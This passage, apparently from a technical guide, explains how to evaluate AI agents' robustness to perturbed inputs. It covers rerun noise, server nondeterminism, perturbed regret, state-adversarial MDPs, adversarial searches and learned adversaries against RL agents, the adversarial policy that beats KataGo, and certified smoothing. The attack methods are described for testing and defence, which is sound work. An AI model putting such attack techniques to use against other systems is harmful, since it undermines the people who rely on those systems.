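Suppose the wording has no real effect on agent B, and the agent approves 4, 3, 4 and 2 times in five runs of each of four wordings. The observed rates are 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, with a variance of 0.0275. Ŵ is 0.25, so the correction is 0.75 × 0.25/5 = 0.0375 and the corrected variance is −0.01.

A true variance cannot be negative, but its estimate must be able to fall below zero to average zero for a stable agent. The evaluator should keep negative estimates when averaging over requests, because replacing them with zero would make stable agents look sensitive again.

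This formula measures variation among only these four wordings. If the four wordings are a random sample of all the ways customers might write, the evaluator should divide the sum of squares by J − 1 instead of J, then subtract Ŵ/K. The wording variance for agent A would then be about 0.16.

Testing more requests does not remove the bias, because every request has it. Wang derives a similar correction for differences between benchmark questions. In one test with five answers per question, the typical error without the correction was about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

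The evaluator needs to run each wording at least twice, since with one run they can't measure how much the actions vary when the input stays the same. Two runs can be enough when there are many requests, because the errors average out. For a confidence interval, the evaluator should resample whole requests with all their wordings and runs, since results from the same request are related.

The evaluator should also mix clean and perturbed runs in random order. If all the clean runs happen on Monday and the provider updates the model before the perturbed runs on Tuesday, the update will look like an effect of the wording. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) warns that such systematic drift can look like noise. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), which studies how agents choose what to measure, reran its original prompts on the same day as one of its tests of new prompts. The main behaviour had moved by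 at most 1.1 percentage points since the original experiments, so drift could explain only a small change.

Repeating an agent's setup can add far more variation than rerunning the finished agent. *AutoOnboarder* (2026) describes an automatic method for setting up agents to process forms. Three runs of the setup produced agents that submitted 18, 37 and 2 of the same 39 valid forms. An operator who regenerates an agent's instructions every month also needs to measure the variation between setups.

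### Temperature zero and the server

Most servers still give varying results with the temperature set to 0, so this setting usually doesn't remove rerun noise. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

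Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to server load. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers, so the same request can produce slightly different results at busy and quiet times. tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 produced 80 different replies. When the server always added in the same order, all 1,000 replies were identical.

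Rounding matters most when no single next word is highly likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding differences had a negligible effect on words with a probability near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Caching can also change an agent's actions, even when the request is identical. When two requests start with the same text, many servers save time by reusing their earlier calculations for that part. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this with 80 tool-using tasks at temperature 0, processing one request at a time. With caching off, repeated runs were identical. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, reusing calculations changed 37.4% of episodes at 16-bit precision and 82.5% at 4-bit. In a perturbation test, an evaluator could mistake this for an effect of the wording, because a reworded request shares less text with earlier requests and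 so reuses less of the cache. Turning caching off during the test avoids the problem, but if the live system uses caching, the evaluator should also measure how much variation caching adds.

Servers can guarantee repeatable results, but doing so slows them down. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), total output fell by 56% when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer. *CoRun* (2026) describes a newer method that is 15% to 324% faster than this kind of repeatable processing. Customers of a commercial model usually cannot choose such methods, and some cannot set the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, ignores the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*.

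Testing at temperature 0 can also change what the evaluator measures. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) estimates rerun noise from ten runs of one wording, and wording effects from 30 wordings at temperature 0. Suppose an agent decides in a single step and approves a request with probability 0.55 under one wording and 0.45 under another. At temperature 0 it would always approve the first and never the second, so a small difference in probability would become a complete reversal. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55, it would always approve both, and a large difference would disappear. An operator who will run the agent at a higher temperature should test it at that temperature.

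Making an agent repeatable doesn't make its decisions less arbitrary. Suppose the retailer ran agent B on a fully repeatable server with a fixed random seed. Rerunning any one wording would always give the same decision, so rerun noise would be zero. But a small change in wording could still change how a long reply develops, and two wordings might lead to different decisions as often as two runs did before the agent was made repeatable. Testing several seeds would show that no wording is better than another on average. But if the live system always uses the same seed, a customer could still be denied a refund because of a difference in wording as small as a comma.

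## Working out whether changed actions cost anything

To find out whether an agent's changed actions worsen its results, the evaluator scores both the agent and the baseline on clean and perturbed inputs, preferably using the same tasks.

### Splitting perturbed regret into its parts

Let J(π) be a policy's return on clean inputs and J̃(π) its return on perturbed ones. The policy's perturbation loss is L(π) = J(π) − J̃(π). Perturbed regret is then

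J̃(baseline) − J̃(agent) = [J(baseline) − L(baseline)] − [J(agent) − L(agent)],

which rearranges to

perturbed regret = clean regret + L(agent) − L(baseline).

Suppose a baseline and an agent get these scores:

| | Clean | Perturbed | Perturbation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| Agent | 84 | 66 | 18 |
| Regret | −4 | +12 | |

The agent beats the baseline by 4 points on clean inputs but trails it by 12 on perturbed ones, because the agent loses 18 points under perturbation and the baseline loses 2. If the baseline had also lost 18 points, perturbed regret would still be −4, and the agent's loss would only show that the perturbed inputs were harder. The evaluator needs the baseline's loss to tell whether the agent is brittle, because it roughly indicates how much a sound policy would lose.

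The operator also needs to know how common such inputs are. If a share q of live inputs resemble the perturbed ones, expected regret is −4 + 16q, so the agent is a better choice than the baseline when q is below 25%.

For the retailer, L(baseline) is zero when customers reword their messages, because the old rules use only the form. The agent's loss is also zero, since its 60 new errors and 60 corrections cancel out, so perturbed regret stays at −0.06. But suppose 30 of the new errors and only 15 of the corrections are in gift returns. Auditors would uphold 55 of the agent's 100 decisions on gift returns instead of 70, and regret there would rise from +0.25 to +0.40. The evaluator should therefore split perturbed regret by kind of request, as with clean regret.

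Some published figures come from perturbing only the agent's inputs. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) defines regret under attack as the comparator's clean return minus the agent's attacked return. This exceeds clean regret by L(agent), so it would be +14 in the table above. The definition suits the retailer, whose old rules don't use the message as an input, but it can be very misleading when both policies rely on the same sensors.

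Zhang and colleagues show how much this choice matters. They trained two agents to control Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and penalised one for changing its actions when its inputs changed slightly.

| | Clean | Under the most harmful of five attacks | Perturbation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 4,620 | 914 | 3,706 |
| Penalised agent | 4,487 | 2,076 | 2,411 |

With the standard agent as the baseline, the penalised agent's regret is +133 on clean inputs and −1,162 under attack. If only the penalised agent were attacked, its regret would be about +2,540, which would make the more robust agent look far worse. Each agent faced the attack that harmed it most, so the figures under attack compare worst cases, not performance under the same sensor error.

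### The cost of each changed action

The performance difference lemma, which traces regret to particular steps, can also trace the loss caused by perturbed inputs. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, apply it to an agent running on perturbed inputs, with its behaviour on clean inputs as the baseline. The loss at each step is again V − Q, where V is now the return the agent would get if all its inputs from that step on were clean, and Q is the return if it first took the action it chose on the perturbed input and then saw only clean inputs. If the agent always chooses the same action for the same input, an unchanged action loses nothing. Without discounting, the total loss is then the average number of changed actions per episode multiplied by the average loss per changed action. Two changed actions that lose 9 points each therefore reduce the return more (by 18 points) than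 thirty that lose 0.1 each (3 points).

Changing one input at a time helps show which inputs lead to the action changes that lower the score. Chen and colleagues did this with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that scored 3,548 on clean inputs. They added a constant offset to one of its 11 inputs and averaged the score over 20 episodes.

| Offset | Torso height | Torso angle | Torso angular velocity |
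|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,283 | 3,581 | 3,476 |
| 0.2 | 2,169 | 3,576 | 3,396 |
| 0.3 | 1,501 | 3,469 | 1,627 |
| 0.4 | 1,094 | 3,584 | 415 |

An offset of 0.4 in the torso angle made no clear difference, while the same offset in angular velocity reduced the score by nearly 90%. Height mattered most for offsets up to 0.3 and angular velocity mattered most at 0.4, so a test at a single size could lead an engineer to improve the wrong sensor. The inputs have different units, so the engineer should also check which of these offsets a real sensor could produce.

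Chen and colleagues then choose a tolerable loss and estimate how large an error in each input can be before the agent's loss exceeds it. In 37 of 48 tests, the largest loss they could cause stayed within the tolerance.

However, they set the tolerance in discounted return, which can hide serious failures. For one Hopper agent with a tolerance of 40, no attack reduced the discounted return by more than 30.8, but one cut the undiscounted total from 3,203 to 1,198. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away has less than 1% of its full weight, so a robot that falls over late in an episode loses little discounted return. An operator who cares about the whole episode should measure perturbation loss without discounting.

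### The state-adversarial decision process

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. Zhang and colleagues add to this model an adversary that chooses what the agent observes. When the true state is s, the adversary can show the agent any state ŝ in the perturbation set B(s). The agent acts on ŝ, but the reward and the next state depend on s. They call this a state-adversarial Markov decision process.

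The agent's value against the worst adversary satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · [ r(s, a) + γ E Ṽ(s′) ],

where s′ is the next true state. The observed state ŝ appears only in the agent's choice of action. Starting from any guess and applying this formula repeatedly gives the exact worst case for a fixed policy, provided that the problem is small enough to list all its states.

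Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions. Action 2 is right in the first state, and action 1 is right in the other two. The right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that is always right earns 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. But the adversary in this example can make any state look like any other. It disguises the first state as the second and the others as the first, so the policy always chooses wrongly and earns 0. A policy that chooses at random earns 50 with or without the adversary.

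If the random policy is the baseline, the first policy's regret is −50 on clean inputs and +50 on perturbed ones. The decomposition gives the same regret on perturbed inputs: −50 + 100 − 0 = +50.

The same example shows that there may be no policy that does best against an adversary from every starting state. Always taking action 1 earns 0 from the first state and 100 from each of the other two, so it does worse than random choice from the first state and better from the others. If all three starting states are equally likely, it averages 67, compared with 50 for random choice. An evaluator who compares worst cases therefore has to say how often each starting state occurs.

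The model covers errors in what the agent observes, but not changes in how the world responds. A warehouse robot that tolerates faulty distance readings may still slide into a shelf on a wet floor, because the right action for a dry floor is now wrong. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that consistent actions across similar states do not guarantee robustness to changed dynamics.

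The model's inputs don't have to be numeric, so B(s) could be a set of rewordings of one refund request. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) draws on this model for the safety of language models in long conversations.

### What action stability can guarantee

Zhang and colleagues prove that a policy whose action probabilities barely change cannot lose much return. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action distributions at any true state s and any ŝ in B(s). Then, for every starting state,

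V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α · D, where α = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · r_max,

and r_max is the largest absolute reward.

The proof treats the agent with perturbed inputs as a second policy that sees the true state but has slightly different action probabilities. It then applies an earlier theorem by Achiam and colleagues about the difference in return between two policies, which has two parts:

- **Immediate rewards.** Moving probability D from an action that earns r_max to one that earns −r_max costs 2 · r_max · D.
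- **Later rewards.** A different action can lead to a different state, which affects everything afterwards. This costs at most 2γ/(1 − γ)² · r_max · D. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because the agent can go wrong at any step, and the other because a single error can spoil all the steps that follow.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802. The published constant is slightly too small. The immediate loss of reward can recur at every step, so its term should also be multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which raises α to 20,000.

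Both constants are too large for the bound to be useful in most practical cases. Returns in this case lie between −100 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 200, and the bound exceeds 200 once D is above about 0.01. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the largest possible loss is 100, and the bound exceeds that once D is above 0.005. A rewording that lowers the probability of approval from 0.95 to 0.93 gives a distance of 0.02. For an agent that always takes its preferred action, D is 1 as soon as one perturbation in one state changes that action.

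The constant is so large because the theorem has to hold even in environments where the agent can't recover from a single mistake. Compare two environments where the right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns −1. In the forgiving one, a mistake affects only the current step. In the unforgiving one, the agent earns −1 at every step after its first mistake. Suppose the agent is always right on clean inputs and wrong with probability D on perturbed ones.

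| D | Loss, forgiving | Loss, unforgiving | Published bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 100.5 | 198 |

At the smaller distance, the bound is close to the true loss in the unforgiving environment and about 100 times too high in the forgiving one. Action stability is the same in both environments, so an evaluator cannot use it to infer the loss without also knowing how much mistakes matter in each one.

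Pedley and colleagues use the same constant but average the distance over the states the agent visits on clean inputs. If the agent's action changes completely in one visited state out of 10,000 and nowhere else, the bound falls from 19,802 to about 2. The bound is much tighter when instability is rare, but it is still useless when the average distance is above 0.01.

They also derive a bound from the size of the network's weights, which they acknowledge can be loose. Pruning, or deleting weights, can never increase this bound. Deleting every weight would reduce it to zero, but the network would be useless because it would give the same output for every input. In their experiments, moderate pruning raised return under attack to between 1.1 and 1.6 times that of the unpruned network. On Walker2d, though, robustness collapsed once they pruned more than half the weights.

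### Stable agents that fail and unstable agents that do well

Perfect stability guarantees zero perturbation loss, but clean regret can still be high, as it is for the agent that denies every refund request.

Instability can also be harmless. Suppose a warehouse robot can pass a shelf equally well on either side. If a 1 cm change in its distance reading makes it go left instead of right, its flip rate is 100% and the total variation distance is 1, but it loses nothing (V − Q is zero). If the same change made it switch sides halfway round, the loss would be large, and a robot that kept switching might never get past the shelf.

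*Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) reports both flip rates and scores for a simulated motorway task in which an attacker altered the car's observations at a few chosen moments. RADIAL and WocaR are earlier defences, and the paper introduces the three methods whose names begin with "RAD-".

| Method | Attempted attacks | Attacks that changed the action | Score |
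|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL | 6 | 5% | 4.16 |
| RAD-PPO | 7 | 10% | 18 |
| WocaR | 6 | 12% | 6.63 |
| RAD-DRN | 6 | 40% | 9.9 |
| RAD-CHT | 8 | 60% | 20.1 |

Belaire and colleagues put the score without attacks at about 22 for every method. Under attack, RADIAL changed its action least often and had the lowest score, while RAD-CHT changed its action most often and had the highest. RAD-PPO and WocaR changed their actions at similar rates but had very different scores. Their explanation is that RADIAL's training makes a successful attack less likely but does little to limit the damage when one succeeds.

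These figures are weak evidence, because there were only six to eight attacks and the number of episodes is not stated. They are also hard to reconcile. If RADIAL faced six attacks per episode and 5% succeeded, the attacks changed an average of 0.3 actions per episode. At least 70% of episodes would then have had no changed action and should have scored about 22. For the overall average to be 4.16, the other episodes would have had to average about −37.

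Their main results are more reliable because they are averaged over 50 random seeds, but they do not include flip rates. An adversary trained to minimise the score reduced RADIAL's score from 28.55 to 2.42 and an undefended agent's from 22.8 to 13.63, while RAD-CHT's fell only from 21.83 to 21.1. With the undefended agent as the baseline, RADIAL's regret is −5.75 without the attack and +11.21 under it.

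### Training an agent to avoid costly mistakes

What Belaire and colleagues call regret is the difference between a policy's own value without an adversary and its value with one. In the terms used here, that is perturbation loss. Minimising its worst case directly would require a search over every possible adversary, so they use an approximation that the agent can learn step by step:

δ(z) = r(z, a) − min over s in N(z) of r(s, a) + γ E δ(z′).

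Here z is what the agent observes, a is the action it takes, N(z) is the set of true states that could have produced that observation, and z′ is the next observation. At each step, the formula adds the difference between the reward the agent expects and the lowest reward the same action could earn if the observation is wrong.

Suppose a car's sensor shows a gap of 20 m to the car ahead, but the true gap could be from 15 to 25 m. Keeping the same speed earns a reward of 1 if the gap is 20 m and −4 if it is 15 m, so it adds 5 to δ. Slowing down earns 0.7 in either case and adds nothing. An agent that minimises δ slows down, which leaves enough room that a sensor error does little harm. Its later actions may still change when the reading changes, but those changes reduce the reward by less.

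Minimising δ alone can make an agent too cautious. One version therefore maximises V − βδ, where β sets the weight on caution. If only the current step counts, the car slows down when β is 0.1, because 0.7 is more than 1 − 0.5. It keeps its speed when β is 0.05, because 1 − 0.25 is more than 0.7.

The approximation predicts the next state as if the current observation were correct. It therefore counts the immediate loss of reward from a misreading but not the worse situations that may follow. It is also of little use when most actions earn the same immediate reward. In the video game Pong, RAD-DRN scored 14 under one attack, while RADIAL kept the maximum score of 21.

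### Small changes that push many decisions the same way

An agent may change its actions because it has learned to respond to a spurious feature, a detail that correlated with the right action in training but does not determine it. Researchers call such a feature non-robust if it helps the network make good choices in training but can be altered by a tiny change to the input.

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, looked for shared adversarial features in agents trained on six Atari games. Korkmaz took one random frame, computed a very small change that would alter the agent's action there, and added the same change to every frame of a different episode. Korkmaz measured the impact on a scale where 0 means no loss and 1 means a score as low as the agent would get by choosing the worst action every time.

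Random noise of the same size had an impact of 0.03 to 0.08, while the computed change had an impact of 0.52 to 1. Changes computed in one game also did harm in others, with an impact of 0.31 to 0.99. A second way of computing the changes was much less consistent, with an impact of 0.02 to 1 even within the same game.

The input changes often pushed different decisions towards the same action. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the altered actions became one particular action, and in JamesBond 35% did. The JamesBond result also shows that the impact depends on which action the agent switches to. When Korkmaz computed a new change for every frame, the agent switched to various actions and the impact was 0.10. A single change applied to every frame had an impact of 0.61, because it kept making the agent choose an action that stopped the player from jumping far enough to clear obstacles.

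Korkmaz argues that these patterns are evidence of non-robust features. That is plausible, but the agent may also shift towards one action because it is the second choice in most states, in which case almost any disturbance would produce it. Trying several unrelated changes of the same size would help separate the two explanations. The shift should appear under only some of the changes if a spurious feature causes it, but under all of them if the action is a common second choice.

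The retailer can run a similar test on its refund agent. If adding "Thanks in advance" changes one decision from approval to denial, the evaluator adds the phrase to several hundred other requests. If many of those decisions also changed from approval to denial and few changed the other way, that would suggest that the phrase makes the agent more likely to deny requests.

### Telling the causes apart

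Perturbed regret and action stability together narrow down what is wrong with an agent, but each combination has more than one possible cause.

| Perturbed regret | Action stability | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Sound policy, or changes too mild to reveal a problem | Larger harmless changes, and changes that should alter the action |
| Low | Low | Indifference between equally good actions, or gains and losses that cancel out | Try each action from the same state and compare returns |
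| High | High | Ignored input, or a consistent mistake | Vary one relevant fact and see where the action changes |
| High | Low | Spurious feature, or narrow margin between actions | Apply the same change to many inputs and check which ones flip |

When an agent has low regret but also low stability, its switching is harmless if the actions it switches between lead to equal returns. To check this, the evaluator restores a saved state and tries each action several times. The refund agent would fail this check because each of its 120 changed decisions gains or loses a full point, even though the gains and losses cancel out. If the mix of requests changed, the losses could outweigh the gains.

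An agent can have **high regret and high stability** if it ignores the delivery date or misunderstands the refund window. To tell which, the evaluator keeps the rest of a request fixed and moves the delivery date earlier, one day at a time. An agent that ignores the date never changes its decision. If the window is 30 days, an agent with the wrong rule might switch from approval to denial after 14, which shows that it reads the date but applies the wrong limit.

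When regret is high and stability is low, the evaluator should first check whether the instability is causing the regret. If perturbation lowers the baseline's score from 80 to 78 and an agent's from 68 to 66, the agent's perturbed regret is +12, the same as for the agent that fell from 84 to 66. But this agent loses no more than the baseline, and its regret was already +12 on clean inputs. Making its actions more consistent would do little to reduce that regret.

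If the agent loses much more than the baseline, the cause may be a spurious feature or a narrow margin, where the agent only slightly prefers one action to another. Suppose two refund agents each change 60 of 1,000 decisions when customers add "Thanks in advance", after the evaluator has allowed for rerun noise. For 200 of the 1,000 requests, each agent's probability of approval without the added phrase is between 0.4 and 0.6.

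| | Narrow margin | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Changes among the 200 close decisions | 52 | 14 |
| Changes among the other 800 | 8 | 46 |
| Approval to denial | 31 | 57 |
| Denial to approval | 29 | 3 |
| Changes after adding "Best wishes" instead | 58 | 4 |

The first agent's decisions change mainly when they were close, in both directions and whichever phrase the customer adds. The second agent's decisions change even when they were not close, but only in response to one phrase and nearly always towards denial.

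A narrow margin can look like indifference because the agent gives two actions similar probabilities in both cases, but with a narrow margin one action leads to a better outcome. If auditors would uphold a denial but overturn an approval, a near-even split between the two means that the agent cannot tell which is right. Its probabilities and value estimates may be wrong in exactly these cases, so the evaluator has to compare the actual outcomes.

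Even an agent with an excellent clean score needs to be tested on perturbed inputs. In a forum post promoting *ARCUS-H*, a tool for stress-testing trained agents, its developers report a correlation of only 0.24 between clean return and a stability score across 51 combinations of training method and task. Clean return therefore accounted for about 6% of the variation in stability. The exact figure deserves little weight because the source is promotional and the score combines sensor noise with other faults, such as failing motors.

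## Searching for the worst small change and proving limits

An evaluator can bound the worst case from two sides. A search looks for input changes that lower the agent's return as far as possible, and the true worst case is at least as bad as anything the search finds. A certificate is a proof that, as long as input changes stay within a set size, the agent's action cannot change or its return cannot fall below some level.

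### Why random changes understate brittleness

Random errors in many readings mostly cancel out. Suppose a robot adds 111 sensor readings, each with an error of up to ε, to set a motor command. Independent random errors typically shift the command by about ε√(111/3), or 6ε. If every error has size ε and the same sign, the command shifts by 111ε, about 18 times as much. Random testing would almost never produce that combination, but a search can find it by moving every reading as far as allowed in the direction that raises the command.

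A searcher can also save the most harmful errors for moments when a walking robot is off balance, whereas random noise hits those moments only by chance.

### Setting up the search

The evaluator first decides what the searcher may alter. For a warehouse robot, the searcher might be allowed to alter the distance and speed readings within their calibrated errors, but not the real position of the shelf. Using the same perturbation set as in the random test makes the two results comparable.

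The search also needs limits on the size of each change, the number of steps at which it can make one, and computing time. Some searches need the agent's gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each input affects the output. Others only run the agent and record the results, so they also work on a baseline made of fixed rules.

The search needs an objective to maximise, such as the change in action or the loss of return. The largest loss it finds is a lower bound on the agent's worst-case perturbation loss. A weak search makes a brittle agent look robust, so a fair estimate of perturbed regret requires searching equally thoroughly against the agent and the baseline.

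Evaluators often try many searches and report the most harmful one, which can overstate the damage. If returns have a standard deviation of 1,000, an average over 50 episodes has a standard error of 141. The lowest of 100 such averages would be about 350 points too low even if all the searches were equally harmful. Rerunning the selected search on new episodes removes this bias.

### Changing the action or lowering the return

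Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the state-adversarial decision process, built two searches with different aims. The maximal action difference attack looks for the observation ŝ that moves the agent's average action μ furthest from its clean value. It maximises

(μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ)),

where Σ is the covariance of the agent's own random variation. A shift therefore counts as large if it is large compared with that variation. The search uses no information about rewards.

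The robust Sarsa attack instead looks for the action with the lowest estimated return. It trains a second network to estimate Q(s, a), the return the agent would get by taking action a in the true state s and then following its policy π. Sarsa is a standard method for learning such estimates. "Robust" refers to a penalty on estimates that change sharply when the action changes slightly. The attack then adjusts ŝ to make Q(s, π(ŝ)) as low as possible.

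The Robust Sarsa attack cut the standard Walker2d agent's score from 4,620 to 914. The same agent scored 4,480 with random noise and 4,469 under the maximal action difference attack, so searching for large changes in action did hardly more harm than the noise.

Robust Sarsa evaluates each change as if the agent's later inputs will be clean. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained an adversary that plans ahead. At each step, the adversary sees the true state and chooses how to change the agent's input. Its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. The agent stays fixed, so the adversary can treat it as part of the environment and doesn't need its gradients. With neural networks, this method finds strong attacks, but not necessarily the worst possible one.

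They tested it on four simulated robots, including a newly trained Walker2d agent.

| Robot | Clean | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

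The last two scores are negative because the robots moved backwards. Ant lost 426 points to random noise and 6,559 to the learned adversary.

Testing with random noise can rank the less robust agent higher. Under random noise, an Ant agent trained with a penalty for changing its actions scored 4,986, while the standard agent scored 5,261. When each agent faced its own learned adversary, the penalised agent scored 2,511 and the standard agent scored −872.

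Policies can be brittle even without a neural network. The 2021 paper also solves a small grid world exactly, and the resulting policy always reaches its target on clean inputs. An adversary that shifts the observed position by one square can make the agent walk into a trap repeatedly. A policy that remembers its earlier observations avoids nearly all of this harm.

More recent work has extended these searches to other systems. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for varied situations in which a fixed policy for several interacting agents fails. It needs neither gradients nor training. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a learned searcher to a network that decodes errors in quantum computers. The searcher succeeded 91.2% of the time at first and 16.2% after the researchers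 trained the network on harmful inputs. But a newly trained searcher found a different weak point, so the failure of an old search is weak evidence that a repair worked.

### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weaker versions, and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

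The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength by getting it to lose a large ring-shaped group of stones. It still won 72% of games when KataGo's search made 10 million visits to possible positions before each move. Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that most amateurs can beat it.

An amateur is therefore a strong baseline against this opponent. If a win scores 1, a loss scores 0 and the amateur always beats the adversary, KataGo's regret relative to the amateur in these games is more than 0.97, or 0.72 with 10 million visits. Its regret would be far below zero against ordinary strong opponents, so an average over normal games would hide the problem.

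Exploitability, a related measure from game theory, needs no baseline policy. It is how much more a perfect opponent could win against a player than against another perfect player. If the players take each colour equally often, perfect play gives each side an average score of 0.5. A 97% win rate against KataGo therefore means its exploitability is at least 0.47. The exact value is infeasible to compute because Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states.

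The adversary makes only legal moves, and KataGo receives the true board. The result therefore concerns positions that the program can reach in play, and does not measure action stability under small input changes. For a refund agent, the equivalent would be a customer who steers the whole conversation, which is a much broader test than rewording one message.

KataGo's developer began adding positions with ring-shaped groups to its training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each.

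| Defence | Result against new adversaries |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-picked positions | Lost 56% of games at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Lost 42% at 65,536 visits; lost 81% to a separately trained adversary at 512 visits |
| A different type of neural network | Still lost to ring attacks |

The first two defences worked well against the attacks used in training but failed against new variants. The adversary that won 81% of games took less than 5% of the computing used to train the program it beat. Another induced KataGo to give away two stones and won 91% of games at 512 visits. In these 2024 tests, no defence withstood newly trained adversaries, although the defended programs were harder to beat when they searched further ahead. Reporting both the win rate and the computing needed to beat a program would capture this kind of partial progress.

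### Proving that an action cannot change

A failed search does not prove that an agent is safe, because a better search might succeed. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) obtains proofs by smoothing the agent. Before each action, the method adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of the observation and averages the agent's value estimates across them. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) uses a version in which the agent picks an action for each noisy copy and then takes the action it picked most often.

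If the best action gets a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up gets p₂, the certified radius is

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. No change smaller than R can alter the action. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared effects on all the inputs.

Suppose σ is 0.1, and 90% of the copies vote to brake while 10% vote to carry on. Applying Φ⁻¹ to 0.9 and 0.1 gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.128.

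The proof works because changing the original observation shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new distributions of copies overlap heavily, so few votes can switch. A change of size 0.05 could reduce the vote for braking to 78% at worst, and a change of size 0.128 could reduce it to 50%, where the two actions tie.

A guarantee with a radius of 0.128 covers only small changes to an image. If every pixel of an 84-by-84 image changes equally, each can change by 0.0015, which is less than half a grey level in an 8-bit image.

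Adding more noise makes the clouds overlap more, but it also blurs the difference between the best two actions. These invented votes show the trade-off:

| Noise σ | Best action / runner-up | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99% / 1% | 0.116 |
| 0.10 | 90% / 10% | 0.128 |
| 0.20 | 70% / 30% | 0.105 |

Wu and colleagues found that noise of 0.01 to 0.03 suited almost every agent in the video game Pong. In Freeway, another Atari game, robustly trained agents gained from noise of up to 1.0.

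The certificate covers only the smoothed agent, which may be much worse than the original. On three Atari games, Sun and colleagues found that smoothing one robustly trained agent lowered its average score from 0.93 to 0.31, on a scale where the standard agent scores 1. They kept scores between 0.93 and 0.99 by training a second network to remove the noise before the agent acts. An operator who smooths an agent therefore must remeasure its clean regret.

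Sampling also reduces the radius. With 100 copies and 95% confidence in each vote share, a vote of 90% to 10% counts as only 78% to 22%, and the radius in the example falls from 0.128 to 0.076. With 10,000 copies it would be 0.121, but the agent would need to process 10,000 inputs for every action.

Averaging value estimates adds another difficulty because the formula then depends on the range of possible values. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the same estimates give a radius of 0.007 if values run from −10 to 10 and 0.086 if they run from −3.5 to 3.5. Wu and colleagues estimate the range from sampled states. If the sample misses extreme values, the certified radius is too large.

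Smoothing can also cause a search to miss damaging input changes. One of Sun and colleagues' smoothed agents scored 34.0 on Freeway without an attack and 32.0 under a standard gradient attack. When the attack accounted for the smoothing noise, the score fell to 6.6.

The lack of a certificate also does not prove that an agent is brittle. Zhang and colleagues used a different method, which bounds the network's outputs directly, and could not certify any of one Pong agent's actions. The agent still kept the maximum score of 21 under attack.

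### Proving a limit on lost return

Smoothing can also give a lower bound on return that does not depend on the total variation bound and its very large constant. The evaluator runs many episodes in which the agent acts on noisy observations, with no attack. If an attacker can change each of H observations by at most ε, the median return under attack is at least as high as the return at this percentile of the noise-only episodes:

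p′ = Φ(−ε√H / σ).

With ε at 0.01, σ at 0.1 and 100 steps, p′ is 16%. If 16% of the noise-only episodes score below 700, the median under attack is at least 700, apart from sampling error. With 2,500 steps, p′ is about one in 3.5 million, so the evaluator would need millions of episodes to estimate the score at that quantile.

Wu and colleagues also derive a bound on the average return, but it is much looser. In the 100-step example, the bound is the average return under noise alone minus 80% of the range of possible returns.

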